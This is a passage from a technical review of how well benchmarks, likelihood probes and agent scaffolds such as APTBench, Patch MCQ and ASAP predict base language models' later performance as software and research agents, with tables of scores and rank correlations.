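|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 0.394 | 0.201 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench XFirst | 0.830 | 0.505 |

With only ten models, ρ has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. HumanEval's negative values are therefore compatible with no relationship, and don't show that models which write better functions become worse agents.

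Saturation is one reason for the weak results. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 80% is uncertain by about six points either way. If most models score within a few points of each other, their order is largely luck. Yu and colleagues point out that their ten models all scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, while their later scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%.

But bunched scores can't be the whole explanation, because the models were even closer together on RepoBench XFirst, between 73.2% and 82.8%, and that test ranked them best. The skills a test covers probably matter too. Repairing a bug requires using code from other files and working out what a program will do, and the two best tests in the table involve those skills.

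A single-step test also hides differences that grow over many steps. Two models that get 95% and 98% of single steps right score only three points apart, but in the first section's 20-step example they would finish 36% and 67% of their runs. A model that answers in one step also never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

Differences in post-training must also weaken these correlations, since each company post-trained its own models. But they can't be the main reason the correlations are weak, because other tests of the same ten base models correlate strongly with the same later scores.

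### How APTBench turns trajectories into questions

APTBench, released in October 2025, was the first benchmark designed to measure base models' potential as agents. Its 5,982 questions cover software engineering and web research. Qin and colleagues made most of them by taking records of successful work by agents or people and cutting them off partway through. The model has to choose or write what comes next, so it doesn't need to reach that point by itself, which most base models can't do.

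The questions test planning, action and "atomic abilities", the team's term for component skills such as finding a bug. The table lists the 3,727 software questions. The installation questions come from the instructions and bug reports of 489 research projects, and the repair questions from agents' trajectories and a subset of SWE-bench.

| What the model has to do | Questions | Where the wrong options come from |
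|---|---|---|
| Choose a plan for installing a project | 437 | The right plan with steps removed, added or reordered |
| Write the next installation command | 1,084 | None (the model writes the answer) |
| Choose a solution to an installation error | 147 | The right solution with steps removed, added or reordered |
| Choose the next step in a repair | 243 | Later steps in the same trajectory |
| Write the next command in a repair | 241 | None (the model writes the answer) |
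| Find the faulty code | 283 | Other code from the same file |
| Choose the patch that fixes a bug | 232 | Models' patches that failed to fix it |
| Choose the test that reproduces a bug | 1,060 | Models' tests that failed to reproduce it |

The 2,255 research questions are in English and Chinese. Some are about short factual answers, and others are about reports. For a report question, the model may have to pick the best of four reports, three of which are damaged copies of the other. A language model damaged the copies by replacing figures with vague words, reversing cause and effect, adding typing errors, or leaving out something the user wanted. It kept the reports similar in length so that length wouldn't reveal the answer.

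A base model may ignore an instruction to reply with a letter, so the test uses few-shot prompting. The prompt contains two or three solved examples followed by the real question, all in the same layout. It ends with "The correct next step plan is (", so the natural continuation is a letter, which a program compares with the stored answer. When the answer is a command, the prompt ends at the start of a code block, and what the model writes there must match the stored command exactly.

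### Two worked examples

In one repair question, the agent has been working on a method that returns the wrong kind of number, and has written a script that reproduces the bug. The options for its next step include running the script again, changing the method to return integers, and checking whether the changes affect other tests. The stored answer is to run the script again, because that is what the agent did next.

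The other two options are steps that the same agent took later. The question therefore tests whether the model can tell how far the work has got, which is a useful skill. But checking the other tests first wouldn't have been a mistake, even though this agent didn't do it.

Commands can be even harder to justify as the only answer. One installation question shows a general plan and six commands, the last two of which install the packages omegaconf and PyYAML. The stored answer installs a package called requests. Nothing in the plan or the earlier commands points to that package, so a model can match the answer only by guessing or by remembering the project's instructions. Many of the other commands must be more predictable, because most of the larger models matched about 40% of these commands.

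In a research example, an agent has to find out which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 attended. It first searches for the president and finds the name Badra Gunba, then searches for Gunba's education. The first results mention Abkhazian State University, but later ones name an agrarian university in Saratov, so the agent stops.

Each step becomes a question with one right option and five wrong ones. After the first search, the right step is to look up Gunba's education. Under the team's rules, wrong options can include ending the task, repeating the first search with different wording, opening an irrelevant page, or choosing the right search but misnaming the tool. In a separate question, the model receives the whole record and has to complete the answer, "Saratov State Agrarian University".

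That last question tests careful reading more than research, since the agent has already found the pages. Exact matching would also reject "Saratov State Vavilov Agrarian University", the form used in one of the search results. Qin and colleagues therefore also report ROUGE-1, a score that counts shared words and would give this answer most of the credit.

### Scores and correlations

Qin and colleagues tested 14 base models. These are the average scores for nine of them.

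| Base model | Software questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 49.9 | 61.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 22.7 | 25.1 |

The team suggests that agentic ability emerges above a certain size, because Qwen3-4B scores much higher than Qwen3-1.7B. The evidence for a threshold is weak, since Llama3.2-3B is nearly as large as Qwen3-4B but scores slightly below Qwen3-1.7B. The team's other explanation, that training data matters most, fits the scores in the table better.

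A failure on one task can distort a model's average. GLM-4.5 scored zero on writing the next repair command, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. Without that zero, GLM-4.5's software average would be 46. GLM-4.5 becomes one of the better software agents after post-training, so it presumably had some of this ability already, and the format or the length of the prompt may have caused the zero. Qin and colleagues found that APTBench agreed better with later agent scores when they left out the questions with very long prompts.

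Yu and colleagues confirmed the reported strong correlation between APTBench and SWE-bench Verified on their own ten models. The ρ was 0.879 for the software average and 0.903 for the research average. Both are higher than the 0.830 for RepoBench XFirst, but with ten models these differences are too small to show that APTBench is better than the best ordinary test. Its advantage over HumanEval and MBPP is much clearer.

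The research questions predicted software repair at least as well as the software questions did. The best predictor, with a ρ of 0.988, was the ROUGE-1 score on 138 questions about extracting answers from Chinese-language search records. With 19 scores and only ten models, at least one correlation was likely to be very high partly by luck. But reading Chinese search results has little to do with fixing Python, so the most likely explanation is that much of APTBench measures a general ability, such as following a long document, that helps with most tasks.

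The software score has another weakness as a forecast. Some of its questions use bugs from SWE-bench, which also includes SWE-bench Verified. A base model that saw fixes for those bugs in training could do well on both.

### The audit

Qin and colleagues say that people checked the questions. But when Yu and colleagues examined 1,682 of the multiple-choice software questions, they classed 727 (43.2%) as invalid, meaning the stored answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. The next table compares the share of invalid questions in each group with how well that group's scores predicted results on SWE-bench Verified.

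| Questions about | Number | Invalid | ρ with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a patch | 232 | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| The next step in a repair | 243 | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Choosing a test | 1,060 | 42.5% | 0.316 |
| Installation errors | 147 | 90.5% | 0.770 |

In one invalid question, a user asks how a project processed a dataset, and the stored answer is to reinstall a software package. In another, two options have identical wording, "I need to run the script again", but only one counts as correct. Such duplicates arise naturally when wrong options are taken from later steps, because agents often repeat a step.

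Some of the audit's verdicts may be wrong, because Yu and colleagues wrote the criteria with help from an AI agent and applied them by automated review, running code where necessary. They were also arguing for a rival test, Patch MCQ, in which the task's verifier checks every option. But the examples they give are clear errors, and a few doubtful verdicts couldn't account for a figure as high as 43%. Qin and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly.

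The installation-error questions are the most puzzling. The audit found only 14 of the 147 valid, yet they rank the models fairly well. In Qin and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the stored answer 82% of the time. Because most of the questions are invalid, that score can't be the share of errors the model knew how to fix.

The team made the wrong options by damaging copies of the stored answer, which suggests an explanation. A model can look for the plan with no missing, harmful or misplaced steps, without considering whether it would solve the user's problem. Spotting the undamaged plan takes some understanding of software, and models that are good at it tend to become good agents.

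Even questions that every model can only guess at needn't change the ranking. Suppose 43% of a test is made up of such questions, each with four options, and two models get 80% and 60% of the remaining questions right. Their overall scores would be about 56% and 45%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 11, which makes it harder to detect, but the better model still comes first on average. The questions about choosing a test may be close to pure guesswork, since all 14 models scored between 21% and 29% on them.

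A developer who is only choosing among existing base models can reasonably use a flawed test that ranks them well. The flaws matter more when developers use the test to guide training. *Youtu-LLM* describes tracking a model with APTBench during agentic pre-training, with extra questions on mathematics and tool use. The 2-billion-parameter model came close to the base version of Qwen3-4B. A rise in such a score could mean that the model plans better, or only that it has become better at noticing damaged text. The correlation across finished models can't show which, because nobody had trained those models to do well on the test. In this case the later agent scores mostly rose too, but a developer wouldn't have known that from APTBench alone.

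### Telling better answers from worse ones

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) take more care over the wrong options in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. Their test, RuDE, gives a base model two answers to the same request and has it pick the better one. The requests involve medicine, law, finance, complicated instructions and creative writing. None involves tools or an environment, so RuDE doesn't test agents, but it covers open-ended work that has no verifier.

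Each request comes with a rubric. One language model writes an answer, and a second checks it against every item and sends it back until it meets them all. The first model then writes another answer of about the same length that fails one to five chosen items but meets the rest. For a doctor's question about treating cardiac arrest, the worse answer might wrongly recommend vasopressin instead of epinephrine but otherwise be sound. The authors checked 100 of the 28,683 pairs by hand and agreed with the labels on 92% of those.

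Li and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. In one, a model found the relevant passage in a good answer and rewrote only that passage to break one item. Two base models of very different sizes then scored almost the same, 79.2% and 80.6%. The edits had left abrupt changes of tone and broken references, which both models could detect without understanding the error. Some of APTBench's damaged plans and reports may have similar traces.

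The other method was to sample 32 natural answers and pair the best with the worst. Choosing between them was too hard, and even GPT-5 picked the better of its own answers only 27.1% of the time.

Across 16 base models, a model's RuDE score had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with the score its post-trained version got for writing its own answers to the same kinds of request. MMLU and similar tests correlated only weakly with performance on the medical requests. But the 16 models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

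A small training experiment gives better evidence that RuDE measures more than model size. Li and colleagues trained three base models with the same reinforcement learning method on medical requests. RuDE had ranked Qwen2.5-14B first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last. After training, the models ranked in the same order, with the 4-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one. Three models would match a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

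It's also unclear exactly what the scores measure. Guessing between two answers should give 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% even on the easiest pairs, and GPT-5 scored 27.1%. Scores that far below chance suggest that something besides poor judgement is reducing them, perhaps replies that contain no valid choice. If so, RuDE partly tests whether a base model can keep to a format after reading thousands of words. Testing that ability could help RuDE predict later performance, but it isn't the same as testing whether a model recognises a good answer.

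Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise a good answer without being able to write one. This gap could matter even more for software agents, because a repair with one wrong character can fail every test.

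## Does the probability given to a correct action predict later performance?

The probability a model gives to a correct action carries more information than a multiple-choice question, which records only whether the model chose the stored answer. A language model gives some probability to any text, so a developer can take an action that solved a task and calculate how likely a base model was to write it. This produces a usable score even for a model that wouldn't write that action in a million attempts, and it takes little compute because the model only has to process the text, not generate it.

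### Bits per byte

Each token in a text costs a model −log₂ p bits, the same penalty that pre-training reduces. Bits per byte (BPB) adds up these penalties over an action and divides the total by the action's length:

BPB = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is a token in the action, p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave it given all the preceding text, and B is the number of bytes in the action. In program code, a byte is usually one character. Dividing by the number of tokens would make comparisons between models unfair, because models split text differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

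A lower score means the model assigned the action a higher probability. Multiplying the score by the action's length gives the total number of bits, n, and the probability of the whole action is 2⁻ⁿ. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical 200-byte action, using scores Yu and colleagues measured for three base models.

| Base model | BPB | Bits for 200 bytes | Probability of the action |
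|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 0.092 | 18.4 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 20.0 | 1 in 1 million |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 29.8 | 1 in 900 million |

These probabilities are tiny because each is the probability of one exact text. A repair with a different variable name or a differently worded explanation would count as a different action, even if it worked just as well. The chance of writing some working repair is much higher. In a related test, described below, Qwen repaired the code at least once in 32 attempts on 47% of tasks, and Nano on 13%.

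BPB can still rank models because they are all scored on the same text, so arbitrary wording raises every model's BPB. For a typical token of four bytes, the scores in the table correspond to an average probability of about 77% for Qwen and 66% for Nano. A difference of that size is easy to detect over thousands of tokens.

### The likelihood of ordinary code

The simplest version of this test uses ordinary code instead of an agent's actions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this when choosing a base model for its coding agent. Cursor took its own private code, which other companies' models shouldn't have seen in training, joined the files in alphabetical order, and added up each model's penalties. It didn't need to divide by length, because every model was given the same text.

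Cursor also tested factual knowledge, with questions based on things earlier versions of its agent had needed to look up. A third test measured state tracking by having the model reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The score was the average number of characters by which it was wrong.

| Base model | Total penalty on private code (lower is better) | Knowledge questions | State-tracking error (lower is better) |
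|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.75 million | 68.9% | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.81 million | 83.2% | 86 |
| GLM-5 | 14.11 million | 79.2% | 92 |

DeepSeek had the lowest penalty and the smallest state-tracking error, but Cursor chose Kimi, citing its strong general performance and how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Cursor didn't build the same agent from DeepSeek, so we don't know whether choosing the model with the lowest penalty would have produced a better agent.

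Cursor tested the link between likelihood and later performance on a smaller Qwen model. It trained three versions on increasing amounts of code, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss on code earned a higher reward. This is encouraging, but those versions had also trained for longer, so any other measure that improved with training would have predicted the reward equally well.

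Similarly, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares three of DeepSeek's base models by the likelihood they give to text kept out of training, measured in bits per byte (BPB), and treats the lowest BPB as a sign of "greater potential".

Giving text a higher probability before fine-tuning does not always predict better performance afterwards. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, varying the data and the training objective. They then fine-tuned every version on the same tasks and compared all 1,225 pairs. The version that gave general text a higher probability before fine-tuning performed better afterwards in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

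This is probably partly because some versions were trained to fill in gaps in text instead of continuing it, which can make a model worse at ordinary prediction but better after fine-tuning. The study also tested only question answering and common-sense reasoning, not agentic tasks. Still, the result shows that likelihood on general text can be misleading when comparing models of the same size. In 70% to 77% of pairs, the better version after fine-tuning was the one that had answered questions more accurately when given a few worked examples, which suggests that a test should resemble the later task.

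### Finding the decisive step

For a coding agent, the most relevant text is an action that solves a coding task. Yu and colleagues' method, which NVIDIA published in October 2026, finds such actions in the successful trajectories of finished agents. It replays a trajectory and reruns the task's tests after the steps that change code. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass:

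T* = min{T : V(P_T) = 1}

P_T stands for all the code changes up to and including step T, and V is 1 if the verifier accepts them and 0 if it doesn't. In the timer example from the first section, the decisive step is the second edit, because a test still failed after the first. The prefix given to a base model is everything before the second edit, including the first edit and the failed test.

Running the tests is the slow part, so the program uses a binary search instead of trying every step in order. It tests the final code, then the code halfway through, and keeps halving the range that must contain the change from failing to passing. With 16 code changes, this takes about five rounds of tests. The search assumes that once the code passes, it keeps passing. If the agent broke its solution and then repaired it, the program might find the later repair, but that action also turned failing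 code into passing code.

Yu and colleagues collected trajectories from three finished models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on DeepSWE, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified. As in APTBench, they gave the base model a trajectory prefix, then tested its next action in three ways.

**Decisive-Action BPB** is the BPB of the action that the finished agent took. The program writes trajectories in the same plain-text layout for all models and counts only the explanation, the tool name and the command's contents, leaving out brackets, labels and other formatting.

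**Patch MCQ** offers the base model four actions and measures how often it chooses the one that worked. Other finished models wrote the three wrong options, each of which failed the task's tests when applied to the same code. The model can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. Each question appears four times with the options in different positions, and the program averages the probabilities, so a habit of favouring the letter A doesn't affect the result.

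In **prefix-conditioned pass@K** (prefix pass@K), the base model writes its own continuation of up to three steps. The task counts as solved if any of K attempts passes the tests, even if the repair looks nothing like the recorded one.

Base models needed some help to act, so the researchers added a line asking for exactly one edit and started the tool call for the model. In a small trial, starting the tool call raised the share of responses with a usable action from 27% to 50%. Because half the responses still failed, this probe partly measures whether a model can keep to a format. The computing setup also affected scores. One model scored zero when the server was overloaded and 34.7% in a clean rerun.

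### Ten base models

The table shows the models' results on two of the probes, using DeepSWE trajectories, and their later SWE-bench Verified scores after their own companies had post-trained them. Random guessing would score 25% on Patch MCQ.

| Base model | Patch MCQ | Prefix pass@32 | Later SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3% | 45.8% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.2% | 40.0% | 79.0% |
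| Hy3-Preview | 50.8% | 26.7% | 78.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.5% | 21.7% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 46.1% | 26.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 38.8% | 25.0% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-Super | 41.2% | 14.2% | 60.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.6% | 10.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 34.8% | 10.8% | 52.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.7% | 2.5% | 38.8% |

With trajectories from DeepSWE, the rank correlation with the later scores is 0.867 for Patch MCQ, 0.951 for prefix pass@32 and 0.964 for Decisive-Action BPB. With trajectories from SWE-bench Verified itself, the three values are 0.903, 0.906 and 0.915. The DeepSWE results are more convincing because its solutions were never public, so a base model is less likely to have seen the repairs in training.

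The probes measure more than model size. Qwen has 35 billion parameters and Nemotron-Ultra has 550 billion, yet they have similar prefix pass@32 and similar later scores.

Ten models are too few to say which probe is best. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but by a rough calculation, the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.97 for Patch MCQ and 0.85 to 0.99 for Decisive-Action BPB. APTBench's values for the same ten models, 0.879 and 0.903, fall inside both intervals.

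The probes are also weaker at distinguishing among good models. Over the six models with the highest later scores, ρ falls to 0.60 for Patch MCQ and about 0.78 for prefix pass@32. Kimi, Nemotron-Ultra and Qwen finished within about two points of each other, and the two probes rank Kimi and Qwen in opposite orders, so a developer would need other evidence to choose among the three.

### Which details matter

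Yu and colleagues found a ρ of 0.915 when they averaged BPB over every step of the DeepSWE trajectories, and 0.964 when they scored only the decisive step. They suggest that earlier steps mostly show whether a model would explore the code in the same way as the agent that wrote the trajectory, and that later steps may have nothing to do with the repair. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The change corrected the order of two pairs of models, and one of those pairs, Kimi and Qwen, finished just 2.1 points apart. Pearson's correlation rose only from 0.960 to 0.965.

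Leaving out the formatting of tool calls improved the rankings on all three sets of trajectories, most on SWE-bench Verified. Agents often solve those tasks early, when the trajectory contains few examples of the format and the base model gives it low probability. Singhal and colleagues also found that formatting dominates the score when it is included.

More attempts didn't always strengthen the correlation between prefix pass@K and later performance. On DeepSWE, ρ rose from 0.915 with 8 attempts to 0.952 with 16, then stayed level. On SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.988 with 8 or 16 attempts but fell to 0.906 with 32, because at that point the best models solved over 80% of the tasks and Nemotron-Ultra matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

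Patch MCQ normally shows the model all four options together. When the researchers instead calculated the BPB of each option separately and picked the lowest, every model scored between 26% and 28% on DeepSWE, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the working repair half the time when it could compare the options, but gave it the lowest BPB only 28% of the time.

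So a base model assigns hardly more probability to a working repair than to a plausible one that fails. Decisive-Action BPB therefore probably ranks models by how well they follow the prefix and predict the sort of code that a competent agent would write next, rather than by how well they recognise correct repairs. Calculating the BPB of the failed repairs too would help check this. If those scores ranked the ten models as well as the scores for working repairs do, the verifier's approval of the action would matter less than the method assumes.

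How Patch MCQ is scored also affects how it ranks the models. When each question appeared only once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Hy3-Preview by 45.6% to 42.7%, but averaging over the four arrangements put Hy3-Preview slightly ahead. The highest correlations are probably somewhat too high, because each probe has several reasonable versions and there are only ten models to compare them on. Results on a new group of models, with the settings fixed in advance, would be better evidence.

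### Does the base model explain the later score?

A high correlation could partly reflect the companies' post-training rather than their base models, since a laboratory that is good at pre-training is probably good at post-training too. Yu and colleagues removed differences in post-training by fine-tuning three base models identically, on 16.8 billion tokens each. The probes in this table use trajectories from SWE-bench Pro.

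| Base model | BPB | Patch MCQ | Prefix pass@32 | SWE-bench Verified after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 53.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% | 28.5% |

All three probes rank the models in the right order, but this is weak evidence with only three models. With DeepSWE trajectories, Decisive-Action BPB and Patch MCQ each rank one pair of models in the wrong order. The experiment is consistent with the larger comparison but adds little to it.

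In a harder test, Singhal and colleagues measured Decisive-Action BPB on DeepSWE trajectories while mid-training a single model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, then fine-tuned each checkpoint in the same way.

| Mid-training tokens | BPB | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.144 | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| 500 billion | 0.140 | 64.5% | 62.8% |

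BPB and the SWE-bench Verified score both changed quickly and then levelled off. But most of the improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, came after BPB had almost stopped falling. The fall in BPB correctly indicated that mid-training helped, but BPB would have been a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

The size of the change is also hard to interpret. In the three-model experiment, Nano and Super differed by 0.049 BPB and by 24.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Here, BPB fell by 0.031, but the score rose by only 3.8 points. The comparison is rough because the trajectories and fine-tuning differ. But agents' trajectories made up a tenth of the mid-training text, so some of the fall in BPB probably came from learning how agents write, which may not make a model much better at repairing software. Singhal and colleagues instead chose between recipes using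 short fine-tuning runs, which take more compute than measuring BPB on a fixed text but measure the later agent's performance directly.

### Whose actions, and which tasks?

A base model could also score well because its training text came from the agents that wrote the trajectories, or from similar ones. Kimi K2 is the clearest case to check, since Kimi K3 wrote some of the trajectories. The probes rank Kimi K2 fifth or sixth of the ten models on DeepSWE, below its fourth place by later score. Prefix pass@K is also less affected by similarity between the training text and the trajectories, because it accepts any repair that works, and it ranks the models about as well as BPB does. Such similarity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could still move individual models up or down.

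Likelihood predicted performance less well in *Agent Behavior Maps*, a larger study of other kinds of task. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) gave 100 openly available models the same 500 trajectories from a text-based household game. They then ran the models as agents in that game, another text game, a function-calling test and a set of simple web tasks. The average probability that a model gave to the recorded actions had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 to 0.33 with its success rate. Model size correlated more strongly with success, at 0.48 to 0.71.

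The pattern of which actions a model gave relatively high probability was more useful. Fujikawa and colleagues subtracted each model's average, then predicted its success from the results of models with similar patterns. In the household game, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for model size. On the web tasks, size was the better predictor.

Scoring every step instead of the decisive one can't fully explain the contrast with Yu and colleagues' results, because they reached 0.915 even when scoring every step. Their ten models may have been easier to rank, or likelihood may be a better predictor for code. All their trajectories come from software projects, as do the later scores they predict best. Agreement was also high on SWE-bench Multilingual, at 0.927 to 0.976, but lower for BPB and Patch MCQ on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks.

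Even in software tasks, the prefix already contains much of the work. By the decisive step, a stronger agent has usually found the faulty code and may have ruled out some repairs. Qin and colleagues object that likelihood measures score a fixed trajectory instead of the model's own behaviour. Prefix pass@K answers part of this objection because the model takes three steps itself, but those steps follow another agent's investigation, so they can't show whether the model would have opened the right file on its own.

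## What happens when a base model is run as an agent?

The direct way to find out whether a base model would open the right file is to give it the whole task. Researchers at Princeton and Google first tried this on a large scale in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). They used PaLM-540B, Google's 540-billion-parameter base model, and left its weights unchanged. Each prompt contained one to six solved examples, written by people, that listed thoughts, actions and observations in order. PaLM continued the pattern for a new task, while a program carried out each action and added the result to the text.

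| Test | Task | PaLM with ReAct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household jobs in a text game | 57% on average, 71% with the best prompt | 37% for an agent trained on expert games |
| WebShop | Buying a product that fits a description | 40% | 29% for trained agents, 60% for expert people |
| Fever | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 60.9% | 57.1% for PaLM without tools |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several Wikipedia pages | 27.4% | 28.7% for PaLM without tools |

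In the game and the shop, a base model given a few examples beat agents that other researchers had trained on thousands of tasks. On HotpotQA, searching Wikipedia didn't help. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and attributed almost half to poor reasoning, including loops in which PaLM kept repeating the same thought and action. Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse with ReAct than with simpler prompts. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories, they did better with ReAct than with any other method.

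It's unclear how much of PaLM's success came from planning. The household prompts contained two solved games of the same type as the new one, so PaLM could often repeat their sequence of steps, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away, with different objects. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that ReAct's success in such games comes from this similarity, and that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can affect performance.

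Researchers have since tested agents almost entirely after post-training, which usually improves their performance. In *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), for example, a small instruction-trained model did better on the household games than its base version. When Qin and colleagues released APTBench in October 2025, they considered most end-to-end agent benchmarks "inapplicable" during pre-training, but a year later most of the same team published a way to run them at that stage.

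### How ASAP works

Qin and colleagues designed ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation) to treat a base model as a system that continues text rather than an unfinished chatbot. It keeps the tasks and verifiers the same and changes only how the scaffold communicates with the model.

The model receives a document that looks like a log of somebody's work, without a system prompt or chat markers. Markdown headings introduce the reasoning, and XML tags mark where each command and each output begins and ends. The model continues the log with some reasoning and one command. As soon as it closes the command, the scaffold stops it, runs the command and adds the real output to the log. The model then writes the next step, up to a limit of 30 steps.

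A task description alone is a poor start for a base model, because many kinds of document could follow it. ASAP so begins the log with the first three steps of a finished agent's trajectory on the same task. For the timer bug in the first section, these steps might search for the function that reads durations and open its file. The base model would still have to write the fix and test it. Every base model gets the same prefix for a given task, and the team checked that the prefixes don't contain the solution.

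ASAP also gives the model one chance to recover from each of two common failures. If the model submits before changing any code, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a hint that at least one source file needs editing. If the model repeats a command without making progress, as PaLM did, the scaffold suggests trying something different. The run ends if the same failure happens again.

### Six base models

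Qin and colleagues tested six base models, with eight runs per task. They ran SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The table shows each model's pass@1.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
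| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 33.0% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 4.0% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 7.1% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% |

All six models solved some tasks of every kind, and the scores are far enough apart to separate strong models from weak ones. GLM-4.5 is many times larger than Qwen3.5-9B but did worse on three of the four tests, so size doesn't explain the ranking. Differences in training data are a more likely explanation, since Qwen3.5-9B is a newer model.

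The base models rarely looked for answers online. In 24,000 software runs, they tried to use the network 144 times, and 17 of those attempts seemed to be aimed at finding an existing solution. Even if all 17 had succeeded by finding one, this would have raised no model's score by more than 0.23 points. This check can't rule out that a model had seen the solutions in pre-training.

Over eight runs per task in SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 solved a wider range of tasks than Qwen3-30B and was much better at repeating a success. Qwen3-30B had a pass@1 of 7.4% and a pass@8 of 24.2%, so it solved 121 of the 500 tasks at least once, but it solved none in all eight runs. MiMo solved 297 tasks (59.4%) at least once and 82 in all eight runs. Counting only the tasks a model solved at least once, Qwen3-30B succeeded in an average of 2.4 of its eight runs and MiMo in 5.1.

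### Why other base models score zero

These results seem to contradict Yu and colleagues' claim that base models' scores on such benchmarks stay near zero. Yu's team gave six base models the SWE-bench Verified tasks with no prefix, and five of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved none.

The sixth was Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 20.2%. It is the only model that both teams ran without a prefix. Qin and colleagues measured 24% on a sample of 100 tasks, which is compatible with 20.2% given the small sample. The other five models weren't in the ASAP study, so the teams' measurements don't conflict. But the difference between base models that solve a fifth of the tasks unaided and those that solve none needs explaining.

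The interaction format is the most likely reason. Qin and colleagues tested four formats on the same 100 tasks, with a three-step prefix and three runs per task.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 42.0% |

JSON is a strict data format in which one missing bracket or quotation mark can make the whole text unreadable to a program. Switching formats changed Qwen's score by almost 29 points, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst of the six models in SWE-agent. A developer who tried only JSON might have concluded that Qwen could hardly repair software.

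Such failures appeared when Yu and colleagues had base models take over from a finished agent. In an early version of their set-up, nearly half of one model's responses continued the transcript as ordinary prose instead of writing an action. In more than half of those responses, the model also made up a tool's output or a message from the user, so the transcript stayed plausible but the model was no longer writing only the agent's part.

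Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, provide the clearest evidence because they changed only the interface. They tested eight base models on part of BFCL, a benchmark in which a model completes requests by calling functions over several turns. Six of the eight scored zero when prompted in the chat format of their post-trained versions. The same six scored between 0.8% and 32.8%, with Gemma-4-31B highest, when given a plain-text format that explained how to call a function but contained no solved example. With 32 attempts per task, Gemma solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once.

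The other two were Qwen3.5 models, which scored 25.9% and 18.9% even in the chat format, the usual interface for agents. The exception in Yu and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-35B, belongs to the same family. They suggest that it is more familiar with agent formats, and the BFCL result supports this explanation. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, the plain-text format lowered the score from 25.9% to 14.9%.

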